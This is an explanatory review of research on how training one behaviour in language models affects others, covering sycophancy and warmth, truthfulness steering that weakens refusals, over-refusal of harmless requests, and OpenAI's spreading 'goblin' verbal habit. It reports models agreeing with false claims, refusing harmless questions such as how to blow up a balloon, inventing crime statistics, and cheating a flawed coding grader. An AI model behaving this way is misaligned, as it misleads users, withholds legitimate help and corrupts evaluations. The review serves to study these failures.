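If sycophancy were a single mechanism, anything that strengthened one form would strengthen the others. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* by comparing three behaviours. Let c be the user's claim, y the model's answer and y* the correct answer.

- Sycophantic agreement: the model repeats a false claim (y = c, but c ≠ y*).
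- Genuine agreement: the model repeats a true claim (y = c = y*).
- Sycophantic praise: the reply contains exaggerated praise of the user, such as "You are brilliant", whether or not the claim is true.

The questions covered simple arithmetic and facts. The researchers kept only those that a model answered correctly when the user gave no opinion, so an inability to subtract couldn't explain why a model agreed that 18 − 12 = 5. For each behaviour, they computed a direction by subtracting one average of activations from another, much as Anthropic did for emotions.

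In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat after layer 30. So the model first represents agreement in general and only later distinguishes agreeing with a correct claim from agreeing with a mistaken one. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout, with cosines below 0.2.

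Separate directions don't prove that a model uses them separately, so the researchers also steered with each one:

h′ = h + αw

Here h is the activation at a given layer, w is the direction for one behaviour, and α sets the strength and sign of the change. The table shows two averages in percentage points, first the change in the steered behaviour and then the larger of the changes in the other two.

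| Steered behaviour | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 / 1.0 | 10.4 / 1.5 | 7.1 / 0.6 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 / 0.4 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 7.6 / 2.2 |
| Praise | 9.3 / 0.4 | 3.9 / 0.0 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

In every case, the intended change was several times the largest side effect. Steering remained selective when the researchers first removed the directions for the other two behaviours. On harder questions about common misconceptions, steering Qwen3-30B toward sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as any other. The separation was less clear in long conversations. Steering toward sycophantic agreement made the model give in earlier than steering toward genuine agreement did, but the two had similar effects on how often it changed its position.

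The design of the examples probably helped to separate the directions. Vennemeyer and colleagues varied praise independently of whether the user's claim was true, so neither predicted the other. In ordinary conversations, flattery and endorsement may often occur together. The study shows that a model can keep the behaviours separate when the examples vary them independently, but it does not show whether they stay separate in ordinary training.

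It also didn't test warmth. Exaggerated praise is only one way of being friendly, and the researchers left out emotional validation, which is closer to what the Oxford models learned. Its findings therefore don't contradict the Claude result, since affection could lead to agreement even if praise doesn't.

The distinction matters when developers test warmer models. OpenAI reported no rise in sycophancy with GPT-5's friendlier personality, but a test that measured only agreement with false claims would miss an increase in undeserved praise.

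### Links in the measure and in the rater

Warmth and sycophancy could also seem linked because people confuse them, or because a questionnaire counts the same thing twice. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, developed a measure for conversations that have no correct answer, such as those about relationships. Across three studies, 877 people read conversations between a chatbot and somebody else and rated the chatbot. The final scale has eight items in three groups:

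- Uncritical agreement, for example supporting the user's viewpoint.
- Obsequiousness, for example showing excessive flattery.
- Excitement, for example seeming enthusiastic about the conversation.

Participants who rated a chatbot as more sycophantic also tended to rate it as more empathetic. The correlation was 0.32 in the second study and 0.24 in the third, but varied greatly across the three groups of items.

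| Correlation with perceived empathy | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Obsequiousness | 0.09 | −0.06 |
| Excitement | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Part of the overall correlation comes from the scale itself. It counts enthusiasm, which is close to warmth, as sycophancy, so a chatbot that sounds eager will tend to score higher on both sycophancy and warmth. But empathy also correlates with uncritical agreement, whose items don't mention tone. People seem to find a chatbot more caring when it agrees with the user, while flattery makes little difference.

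That correlation could still come from the rater. The same person scored both qualities after one conversation, so a good general impression might have raised both scores. The chatbots in these two studies were told either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user, and the challenging ones may really have been less empathetic. Having one group rate empathy and another rate sycophancy would remove the effect of a single person's general impression.

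This kind of confusion can't fully explain the Oxford results, because the researchers checked factual answers against a key. But it can create a real link between warmth and agreement through the reward, if developers train on empathy ratings and raters score replies higher when they agree with the user.

Language models used as raters may make this worse. Rehani and colleagues had GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 apply the scale to 838 conversations. Human raters had scored the sycophantic chatbots about 0.4 points higher for excitement than the challenging ones, on a five-point scale. The models scored them 1.9 to 2.2 points higher. The models may have detected enthusiasm that people missed, or they may have inferred it from the agreement and flattery. If they inferred it, a developer who used such a model to penalise sycophancy could also penalise enthusiasm.

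### Inherited from text or created in post-training

The emotion concepts almost certainly come from pretraining. Hollowell found their main structure in a model with no assistant training. Much of it was already in the token embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent each token before the model takes context into account. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude's base model with the finished assistant and found similar activation patterns, with correlations of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones.

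But a model can inherit the concept of love without inheriting a link from love to agreement. The sycophancy experiment steered the finished assistant, and Hollowell did no steering. To test whether pretraining created the link, researchers could steer both the base and finished versions of one open model toward "loving" in the same conversations. An effect of similar size in the base model would suggest that the link comes from human text.

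Other results suggest that post-training contributes to the link. Yao and colleagues found that models seldom give in to a user's objection before post-training. The personas used by Shah and colleagues had different effects in different models. Developers' pretraining data probably overlap a good deal, so a link that came only from human text should vary less between models. However, the models also differed in size and in how well they could play a character, which could explain some of the variation.

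Anthropic's post-training seems to have made Claude less effusive. Activations of the vectors for "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" rose, and those for "playful" and "enthusiastic" fell. When a lonely user said they no longer needed anyone but the chatbot, "loving" and "empathetic" were highly active before and after post-training. The base model said it was honoured before expressing concern, while the post-trained model stated its concern directly. A model can therefore become firmer while its "loving" vector stays highly active.

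The changes were also similar on neutral and challenging prompts, with a correlation of 0.90. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that training against sycophantic enthusiasm and defensive hostility may have caused them. If so, Anthropic made the assistant's emotional profile gloomier, even for neutral questions, while trying to make it more honest, and the gloom would be a linked trait. But post-training changed many other things too, and there was no version without the training against sycophancy for comparison.

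The evidence best fits a combination of the two sources. Pretraining gives the model the concept of an affectionate person, and probably some of the habits such people have in writing. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that serves users, and ratings can reward it for agreeing with them.

### Why separable traits still move together

Steering can change one behaviour because a researcher chooses the direction, whereas fine-tuning imitates every feature of its examples.

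Suppose that warmth and sycophantic agreement have directions at right angles, so that the cosine between them predicts no side effect. Let u_W be the change in activations when a reply becomes warm, and u_S the change when it endorses a mistake. The model's current replies are never warm and endorse the user's mistakes 20% of the time. The training replies, in this invented example, are all warm and endorse mistakes 50% of the time. If the two changes simply add up, the average change that training aims for is:

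u_W + (0.5 − 0.2) u_S = u_W + 0.3 u_S

The model becomes more sycophantic even though the traits are separate inside it. If the training replies had endorsed mistakes 20% of the time, the second term would have been zero. A similar mixture explains why earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" as though it were a single behaviour. Vennemeyer and colleagues point out that a direction computed from mixed examples overlaps with each behaviour in them, so steering along it changes them all.

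Fine-tuning can also change weights in layers that don't yet distinguish between two behaviours. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, for example, genuine and sycophantic agreement share almost the same direction. Training that strengthens agreement there will probably strengthen both kinds, even if every training example agrees with something true. Steering avoids this only at some layers. It could change the target behaviour substantially, with a side effect no more than a third as large, at 11% to 63% of layers, depending on the model and the behaviour.

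The Oxford result needs a further explanation, because GPT-4o had instructions to keep the facts unchanged when it made the replies warmer. If it followed them, its changes added few endorsements of mistakes to the training data. The data probably also contained few conversations in which a warm reply corrected a user. Such data fit an affectionate friend who avoids contradicting people about as well as one who is affectionate and frank, so the associations the model had before this training largely determine which friend it comes to resemble.

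## Truthfulness training that weakened refusals, and refusal training that blocked harmless requests

Most of the warm models in the Oxford experiment refused about as many harmful requests as the original models did. Truthfulness seems harder to change without affecting refusals. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) used three methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct more truthful, and with each, the model refused fewer harmful requests. Training a model to refuse often leads to over-refusal, in which the model also turns down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

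### Steering a model toward true answers

All three methods steer a finished model instead of training it on true answers. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) strengthens certain attention heads, which are components that carry information between tokens. Earlier research had linked these heads to truthful answers. TruthX shifts activations along a "truthful" direction that a separate network has learned. For the third method, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a very small LoRA adapter on TruthfulQA questions paired with wrong answers. The adapter can push activations along only one direction, so once it had learned to produce false answers, the researchers could subtract its effect to steer the model toward true ones.

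They then gave the model harmful requests from two collections, AdvBench and StrongReject, and used the classifier Llama Guard 3 to label each response safe or unsafe. The table counts every response not labelled unsafe as a refusal. This can overstate refusals, since a model may answer a request safely without refusing it. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that fine-tuned models complied with requests more often than they produced harmful text.

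| Steering toward true answers | Refusals, AdvBench | Refusals, StrongReject | Accuracy, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (toward false answers) | 99.8% | 99.7% | 10.7% |
| 0 | 99.2% | 99.7% | 14.4% |
| 1 | 98.8% | 99.7% | 13.8% |
| 2 | 97.8% | 97.2% | 15.6% |
| 3 | 72.1% | 59.1% | 20.2% |
| 4 | 31.3% | 38.7% | 23.0% |
| 5 | 25.2% | 33.5% | 26.1% |

At steering strengths of 1 and 2, refusals hardly fell, but accuracy hardly improved either. At a strength of 3, accuracy was 5.8 points above its starting level, but refusals were down 27 points on AdvBench and 41 on StrongReject. Steering this hard might weaken refusals whatever the direction. Mahmoud and colleagues could have tested this by steering equally hard along a random direction, but they don't report doing so.

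The study shows the effects of ITI and TruthX on Llama-3-8B-Instruct only in a chart. It reports refusal rates of 74 to 92% for three Llama 2 models with ITI but no rates without it, so it is unclear how much ITI reduced their refusals.

In one of the study's examples, the steering seems to have made the model more willing to answer without making it more accurate, which raises doubts about what the steering changed. When a user asked whether one racial group commits more crimes than another, the original model declined to answer, while the steered model gave crime rates for several groups. All of the rates end in 44.6 or 44.9, so the model probably made them up.

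### Attention heads that support both refusals and false answers

Mahmoud and colleagues think refusals fell because some attention heads carry information about both refusal and hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact). To find the heads that promote false answers, they switched off one head at a time and measured how far the log-probabilities of a wrong and a right answer fell:

influence = (fall for the wrong answer) − (fall for the right answer)

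For example, if switching off a head lowers the log-probability of the wrong answer by 0.5 and that of the right answer by 0.1, the head's influence is 0.4. A positive value means the head supports the wrong answer. The researchers repeated the procedure with harmful requests, comparing a refusal with a compliant answer, to find the heads that support refusal.

They report a "notable overlap" between the two groups of heads but don't give its size. They also found that steering toward truthfulness weakened both groups. When they suppressed the 20 leading overlapping heads and strengthened heads that work against refusal, refusals of harmful requests fell substantially.

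That experiment shows that the 20 heads matter for refusal. If the explanation is right, suppressing them should also make answers more truthful, but the study doesn't report testing this. In both searches, the model chose between options labelled A and B, so some of the shared heads may just help it pick a letter. The researchers found the refusal heads using 157 requests that the steered model had answered, which favours heads that the steering affects. The overlap fits the representation route, but the evidence for it is still weak.

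### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happens through the same heads, because training suppresses those that produce wrong answers and so also weakens refusals. Their remedy uses sparse autoencoders to separate the two kinds of information. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a list of activations as a longer list of features, most of them zero for any given input, and then reconstructs the original activations from them. Because only a few features are active at once, each tends to represent one recognisable thing, even when the original activations mix several.

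Before fine-tuning, the researchers picked out features in the shared heads that respond to refusals but not to wrong answers. The directions of these features define a refusal subspace. At each training step, the method removes the part of the update that lies in this subspace:

g⊥ = g − Π(g)

Here g is the gradient that determines the update and Π(g) is its projection onto the subspace. In two dimensions, if the first axis were the refusal subspace, an update of (3, 4) would become (0, 4). The model can still learn whatever doesn't require a change along the protected directions.

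Mahmoud and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on commonsense questions. They also fine-tuned it on a contaminated version of the data, with 10% added examples of the assistant complying with harmful requests. The table gives refusal rates on AdvBench and StrongReject, in that order, and the average score on seven harmless tasks.

| Training | Refusals after clean data | Refusals after contaminated data | Task score after clean data |
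|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% / 99.7% | – | 67.2% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 90.8% / 90.1% | 14.0% / 28.1% | 68.7% |
| LoRA | 97.1% / 99.0% | 44.8% / 42.5% | 76.4% |
| Guided by a sparse autoencoder | 99.4% / 100% | 96.0% / 98.1% | 75.1% |

The study reports that its method beat standard fine-tuning by about 19 points on the tasks, based on an average of 56.2% for standard fine-tuning. But the seven standard fine-tuning scores it lists average 68.7%, so the gain is only about 6 points.

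LoRA is the closer comparison, since it reached a similar task score. On clean data, LoRA kept nearly all refusals, so the new method had little to improve. On contaminated data, the new method kept many more refusals than LoRA. The choice of features mattered, since protecting random features instead of the selected ones gave refusal rates of only 60% and 77%. Results for Qwen2.5-7B were similar. After contaminated training, its refusal rates were 86% and 70% with LoRA, and 100% and 96.5% with the new method. However, the new method also used about 200 harmful requests that LoRA training didn't have.

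These experiments don't show that the remedy resolves the conflict between truthfulness and refusals. Guided training on clean data raised Llama's TruthfulQA accuracy only from 34.8% to 36.5%. Steering had produced a similarly small gain with little loss of refusals, though that test used a different answer format. A harder test would be to make a model much more truthful while keeping its refusals intact. Training on truthful examples may not achieve such a gain either. *Steer2Edit* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning for truthfulness modestly improved TruthfulQA results, typically with a noticeable loss of general ability.

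### How refusals spread to harmless requests

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tracked how over-refusal developed during training. They fine-tuned three base models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. As the models learned to refuse harmful requests, they also refused more harmless ones with alarming wording, such as "How to kill a python process". By the end of training, the models refused 21 to 34% of such harmless requests in a test called XSTest.

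The explanation uses learning dynamics, the study of how training on one example changes a model's output on others. Let s(x) be the log-odds that a model refuses request x, and p(x) the corresponding probability. Training the model to refuse x moves its weights in the direction that raises s(x) fastest. For another request, x′, the log-odds then change by roughly:

Δs(x′) ≈ η (1 − p(x)) K(x′, x), where K(x′, x) = ∇s(x′) · ∇s(x)

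Here η is the learning rate, and the factor 1 − p(x) makes updates smaller as the model learns to refuse x. K measures how similar the two requests are, based on how much refusing each one depends on the same weights in the same way. This version assumes the model either refuses or answers, while Lu and colleagues use a more general formula for the first token of the response.

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) compares the requests "How do I blow up a house?" and "How do I blow up a balloon?" As an example with invented numbers, suppose repeated training on the house request raises its log-odds of refusal by 6, and raises those of other requests in proportion to their similarity to it. If the balloon request has a relative similarity of 0.8, its log-odds rise by 4.8. If a question about how hurricanes form has a similarity of 0.1, its log-odds rise by 0.6.

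| Request | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Refusal before | Refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blow up a house | −1.39 | 4.61 | 20% | 99% |
| Blow up a balloon | −4.60 | 0.20 | 1% | 55% |
| How a hurricane forms | −4.60 | −4.00 | 1% | 2% |

The model now refuses more than half the time when a user asks about balloons, though no training example mentioned them. Ordinary instructions in the training data reduce refusals, but mainly for requests similar to those instructions. Kim and Kim observed this kind of error in a real model, Llama-3.1-8B, which refused the balloon question after conventional safety training and advised caution when handling balloons.

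Lu and colleagues estimated K for 25 harmful requests, 25 harmless requests with alarming wording and 25 ordinary ones. Similarity between the first two groups was high and stayed fairly stable throughout safety training. They conclude that the models had learned this similarity in pretraining, so the safety examples only had to supply the refusals, which then spread between similar requests. The estimates cover few requests and only the first token, but an experiment that altered the similarity supports the explanation.

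In that intervention, called DCR, the researchers first trained the models to represent harmful requests and alarming but harmless ones differently at a middle layer, then gave them normal safety training. In the balloon example, reducing the similarity from 0.8 to 0.3 would leave the refusal rate at about 6%. The next table compares standard safety training with DCR. The first pair of columns shows results on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests not used in DCR training. The second pair covers harmful requests and counts safe responses as refusals.

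| Model | Harmless refused, standard | Harmless refused, DCR | Harmful refused, standard | Harmful refused, DCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% | 17% | 72% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% | 29% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41% | 15% | 93% | 91% |

DCR used 250 harmless requests from XSTest. Adding the same requests to ordinary safety training helped less. Over-refusal on OR-Bench fell to 47% in Qwen2.5-7B, stayed at 41% in Llama and rose slightly in the smallest model. The separation slightly reduced general ability. Llama's score fell from 61% to 59% on MMLU and from 45% to 39% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions.

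### Harmless wording that triggers refusals

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, examined which parts of a harmful request become associated with refusal. A request to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents also mentions an office and includes the phrase "Explain the steps". Training pairs all of this wording with a refusal. Xue and colleagues use the term "refusal trigger" for what remains of a request after the harmful intent is removed. In this example, the trigger is a question about how to access the cabinet and retrieve the documents legally and securely.

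GPT-4o extracted triggers from the training requests and reworded them in increasingly loose ways. The loosest version of the example asks how to obtain documents safely from an office environment. Before safety training, a third-party version of Llama-3-8B, modified to refuse very little, refused 4% of the triggers. After training on refusals mixed with ordinary instructions, it refused 71% of the triggers and 45% of the loosest rewordings. In a separate test of a Llama 2 model, the ordinary questions it refused produced activations closer to those of the triggers than the questions it answered did.

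This account complements the one from learning dynamics by identifying wording that makes requests similar. If it is right, harmless examples should prevent over-refusal best when they resemble the triggers. Xue and colleagues tested this by replacing about 22,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions with 248 harmless examples built from the triggers. With Alpaca, the modified Llama refused 96% of the mathematics problems in GSM8K and nearly all of the harder OR-Bench requests. With the matched examples, it refused 1% of the mathematics problems and 59% of the OR-Bench requests. It also refused somewhat fewer of the harmful requests in SorryBench, another collection (92% instead of 99%).

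When the researchers built the examples from the loosest rewordings instead, refusals of questions from Koala, a collection of ordinary dialogue, rose from 21% to 60%, so the closeness of the match matters. Reinforcement learning also produced over-refusal, and matched examples again reduced it. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals of harmless requests below the original level, but in their main experiment the rates stayed at or above that level on every test. The original rate for the harder OR-Bench requests was 17%.

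### The refusal statement and the explanation

Safety examples often begin with a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and then explain what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim separated these two parts. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, varying only the responses. The table shows the share of harmless requests that two of the models failed to answer properly on XSTest and OKTest, a similar collection. Partial refusals count as failures.

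| Safety responses in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement and explanation | 61% / 59% | 51% / 45% |
| Statement only | 52% / 56% | 44% / 47% |
| Explanation only | 29% / 40% | 25% / 23% |
| Explanation that names the requested act | 20% / 28% | 17% / 15% |

The statement therefore contributed much more to over-refusal than the explanation did. Models trained only on explanations still refused 94 to 98% of harmful requests, compared with 98 to 100% for models trained on both parts. Explanations that named the act reduced over-refusal further, but Mistral's refusal rate on one set of harmful requests fell to 92%.

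Other experiments suggest that part of the problem is starting every safety response the same way. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before each explanation, Llama failed on 56% and 54% of harmless requests in two tests, almost as many as with a stock refusal. Using 15 different refusal statements reduced the failure rate to 45% on both tests. This is probably because a fixed opening makes all the safety examples reinforce the same first words, so their updates add up. Explanations begin in different ways, so the model learns less of a common response that it could apply to harmless requests that look like harmful ones.

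Kim and Kim also tested whether a model learns to associate a stock refusal with particular words. They added the refusal only to responses about one keyword at a time, such as "shoot", and the other responses contained only explanations. Llama's compliance with harmless requests containing "shoot" fell from 88% to 72%, while its compliance for the other keywords mostly held steady. The effects for "drug", "kill" and "steal" were smaller. For "money", compliance fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when the refusal was added for any of the other keywords instead. With only 50 requests per keyword, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

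### Restricting what safety training changes

Besides changing the examples, developers can limit over-refusal by restricting which parts of the model they train. *Steer2Edit* reports that full fine-tuning for safety often shifted a model's responses as a whole, increasing refusals of harmless requests and lowering performance on other tasks. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) confined safety training to a refusal circuit, a group of components making up less than 1% of the model. Across three models and two training methods, this reduced refusals of harmless requests by an average of 58% relative to unrestricted training and preserved nearly all general ability.

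Yu and colleagues found these circuits in models that had only been pretrained. These models refused 16 to 48% of harmful requests, but none with the circuit disabled, so safety training strengthens a behaviour that already exists in a weak form. Separate searches in the same model found circuits that shared only about a quarter of their components, so training confined to one circuit leaves out other components involved in refusal.

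*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) is another sign that over-refusal is avoidable. It describes fine-tuning guided by probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. Over-refusal on XSTest stayed at or below 6% in every training run, close to the base models, and the method also made Qwen3-14B more honest on MASK. The loss function stops changing the model once a token's probe score is safely within a set margin, which may help keep the effects of training from spreading further than necessary.

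### Is over-refusal a linked trait?

In the truthfulness experiments, steering a model toward truthfulness weakened its refusals. Over-refusal is a less clear example of one trait affecting another, because the model learns to refuse, as developers wanted, but also refuses harmless requests. This could be poor generalisation of a single trait. But developers want only refusals of harmful requests, and they measure refusals of harmless ones separately. If these count as two traits, training for the wanted one also brought the unwanted one.

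Researchers also disagree about whether the two kinds of refusal are separate inside a model. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared them in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using harmless tasks such as translating an alarming sentence or judging its sentiment. Refusals of harmful requests shared one direction, and removing it cut the rate of these refusals from 68% to 20%. The directions for over-refusals varied by task, and removing the shared direction reduced over-refusals less. Correcting each task separately eliminated over-refusal and preserved more of the intended refusals.

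The average over-refusal direction had a cosine of 0.41 with the direction for harmful refusals. This is weak evidence that the two partly overlap, because the researchers computed both directions by subtracting the same average, that of harmless requests the model had answered. If the averages for answered requests, over-refusals and harmful refusals were all equally far apart, the cosine would be 0.5 without any special connection between the two kinds of refusal. Correcting one kind affected the other less, which is better evidence that they are separate traits.

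These findings concern one finished model, so they don't contradict the account from learning dynamics. Refusals could spread from harmful requests to harmless ones during training, and the two kinds of refusal could still end up with different representations. It makes sense to treat over-refusal as a linked trait, because developers can change it separately from the refusals they want. The same mathematics could describe the truthfulness case, where an update that makes true answers more likely could make refusals less likely if the two depend on the same weights in opposite ways. Over-refusal is easier to anticipate, because the harmless requests at risk often share words with the harmful ones used in training.

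## The Nerdy personality and the spread of goblin metaphors

OpenAI trained its models to write playfully for ChatGPT users who chose the optional "Nerdy" personality. Starting with GPT-5.1, the models increasingly compared things to goblins and gremlins, including in conversations that didn't use that personality. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) traces the habit to a reward signal that usually gave higher scores to answers containing these words.

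Users reported phrases including "sensible little goblin" and "because ovens are filthy little goblins", according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026). In the Nerdy system prompt, OpenAI asked for an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The parts of the prompt that OpenAI has published don't mention creatures.

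### How OpenAI traced the habit

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. OpenAI didn't find the increases alarming at the time, and it gives no absolute rates.

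Staff and users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI found that the goblins clustered in one personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. From these shares we can work out how much more often the word appeared in a Nerdy response than in any other:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI argues that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. But the clustering alone doesn't show that training caused it, because a prompt that asks for playful language will produce more odd metaphors anyway.

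OpenAI then used Codex, its coding tool, to compare responses generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring responses with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. OpenAI doesn't report how much higher the scores were.

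Finally, OpenAI tracked the words during training, both with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both conditions, although the Nerdy reward applied only when the prompt was present.

Two things had gone wrong, either of which can happen without the other. The reward favoured a word that merely accompanied the wanted style, and the model also used that word where the reward didn't apply.

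### Rewarding a feature that accompanies the wanted style

An earlier case at OpenAI involved only a poorly chosen reward. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a team there under Paul Christiano trained a GPT model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. Descriptions of wedding parties scored very well, so the model learned to steer every text toward one. At least once, it broke off a story and began an unrelated one about a wedding. The reward applied to every prompt, so the habit could not spread beyond the prompts where it was rewarded.

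Even a small advantage in score can make a rare word much more common. Let p be the share of responses that mention a goblin, and d the difference in average score between responses with and without one. In an idealised form of reinforcement learning, each response becomes more likely in proportion to how far its score exceeds the average. One update with step size η then changes p by:

Δp = η d p (1 − p)

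While p is small, each update multiplies it by about 1 + ηd. If ηd is 0.02 (an invented figure) and one response in 1,000 mentions a goblin before the first update, about seven in 1,000 will do so after 100 updates.

Answers with goblins in them may have scored higher because they were also funnier or more informal, rather than because of the word itself. OpenAI's comparison held the task constant but not the rest of the answer. Replacing "goblin" with a plain word and scoring the same answer again would separate the two explanations, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this. Training would have spread goblins in either case, because reinforcement learning scores whole responses.

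### Why the word appeared without the Nerdy prompt

A model uses the same weights with and without the Nerdy prompt, so an update made in one condition can change its behaviour in the other. The equal relative increases suggest that the effect of the updates depended very little on whether the prompt was present.

Suppose, as an invented example, that training triples the share of responses containing the word "goblin", from 0.8% to 2.4% with the Nerdy prompt and from 0.01% to 0.03% without it. The word is still 80 times more common with the prompt, so the habit can look almost exclusive to the Nerdy personality even though it grew by the same factor without the prompt.

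However, another reward signal or a batch of training data could have raised goblin mentions in both conditions at once. To rule this out, OpenAI would have to train the model again without the Nerdy reward and see whether goblins still became more common in ordinary conversations. It has published no such experiment, and says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from Nerdy training.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested how well a habit of mentioning goblins stays within the prompt it was trained under. They told a small model to mention a goblin in every answer to ordinary questions. Then they fine-tuned models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on those answers, each under a single system prompt, and counted mentions of goblins under other prompts.

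The results depended on the training prompt. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Llama-3.1-8B mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers with that prompt and 50.5% with others. Training under the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt had a much narrower effect, with a rate about 62 percentage points higher under that sentence than under other prompts. Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt. If so, training under a prompt that evokes something close to the default would change the model's behaviour under all prompts, while training under a more distant one would have a local effect. Across four trained behaviours, the further a prompt's activations were from the default's, the more the behaviour tended to stay confined to that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama.

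When a model already had the habit of mentioning goblins, the mentions did not stay within the Nerdy personality, although the result for the Nerdy sentence, taken alone, would suggest that those of OpenAI's models should mostly have done so. The table shows how often models mentioned goblins, averaged over three training prompts.

| Goblin training | Under the training prompt | Under other prompts |
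|---|---|---|
| With no system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Under one specific prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt, then under the specific prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The first column of the first row gives the rate under the specific prompts used in the other two rows. Once a model mentioned goblins by default, further training under one prompt raised the rate under the others from 46.4% to 68.0%. This may be closer to OpenAI's situation, since a third of ChatGPT's goblin mentions already came from outside the Nerdy personality when the company investigated GPT-5.4. But this result can't explain how the word first appeared outside that personality.

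These goblin experiments used supervised fine-tuning, whereas OpenAI applied its reward through reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues separately used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a flawed grader, under a prompt that described the model as an expert programmer. After training, the model cheated in about 50% of its answers under that prompt, 42% with no system prompt and 54% under a prompt that told it not to cheat. Reinforcement learning can therefore spread a behaviour well beyond the prompt used in training, although the experiment didn't test verbal habits or a persona like Nerdy.

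### From one model's answers to the next model's training data

Transfer within one training run can carry a word into ordinary conversations. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop that can pass it on to later models:

1. A reward signal gives high scores to playful answers.
2. Some of the high-scoring answers contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. Reinforcement learning makes such answers more likely, so the word appears more often in what the model writes during training.
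4. Developers reuse some of those responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model trained on them learns to imitate the word along with everything else, and becomes more likely to write it again.

Supervised fine-tuning, the last step, uses no reward scores, so the model can learn to use the word "goblin" without the reward that made it common. If a training example comes from a conversation without the Nerdy prompt, or if developers leave the prompt out of the example, the model learns to use the word by default.

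This could explain why GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did outside the Nerdy personality, even though GPT-5.5 never launched with that personality. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that the model overused the words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", while most of its uses of "frog" were legitimate.

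GPT-5.5 may also have picked up the habit from its own reinforcement learning, which may still have included the Nerdy reward because training began before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI doesn't say whether it did, or how much each source contributed. Some press accounts are less cautious. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* states as fact that a feedback loop spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI showed that the reward favoured creature words and that these words were in the later model's data, which makes the loop plausible. To measure the loop's effect, OpenAI would have to train GPT-5.5 on the same data without the creature examples.

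### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The drop is weak evidence that the model itself changed, because mentions would fall to about a third of their earlier level if former Nerdy users received ordinary responses from the same weights.

For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered out data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 was too far along for this, so OpenAI instructed Codex never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that people outside the company noticed the instruction shortly after GPT-5.5's release, and that OpenAI gave its explanation within days.

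The instruction applies only to Codex and does not change the model's weights. Gizmodo describes what appear to be chat logs posted by Barron Roth, a Google employee who ran GPT-5.5 agents in another program, Openclaw. In them, at least one agent used "goblin" several times in one day.

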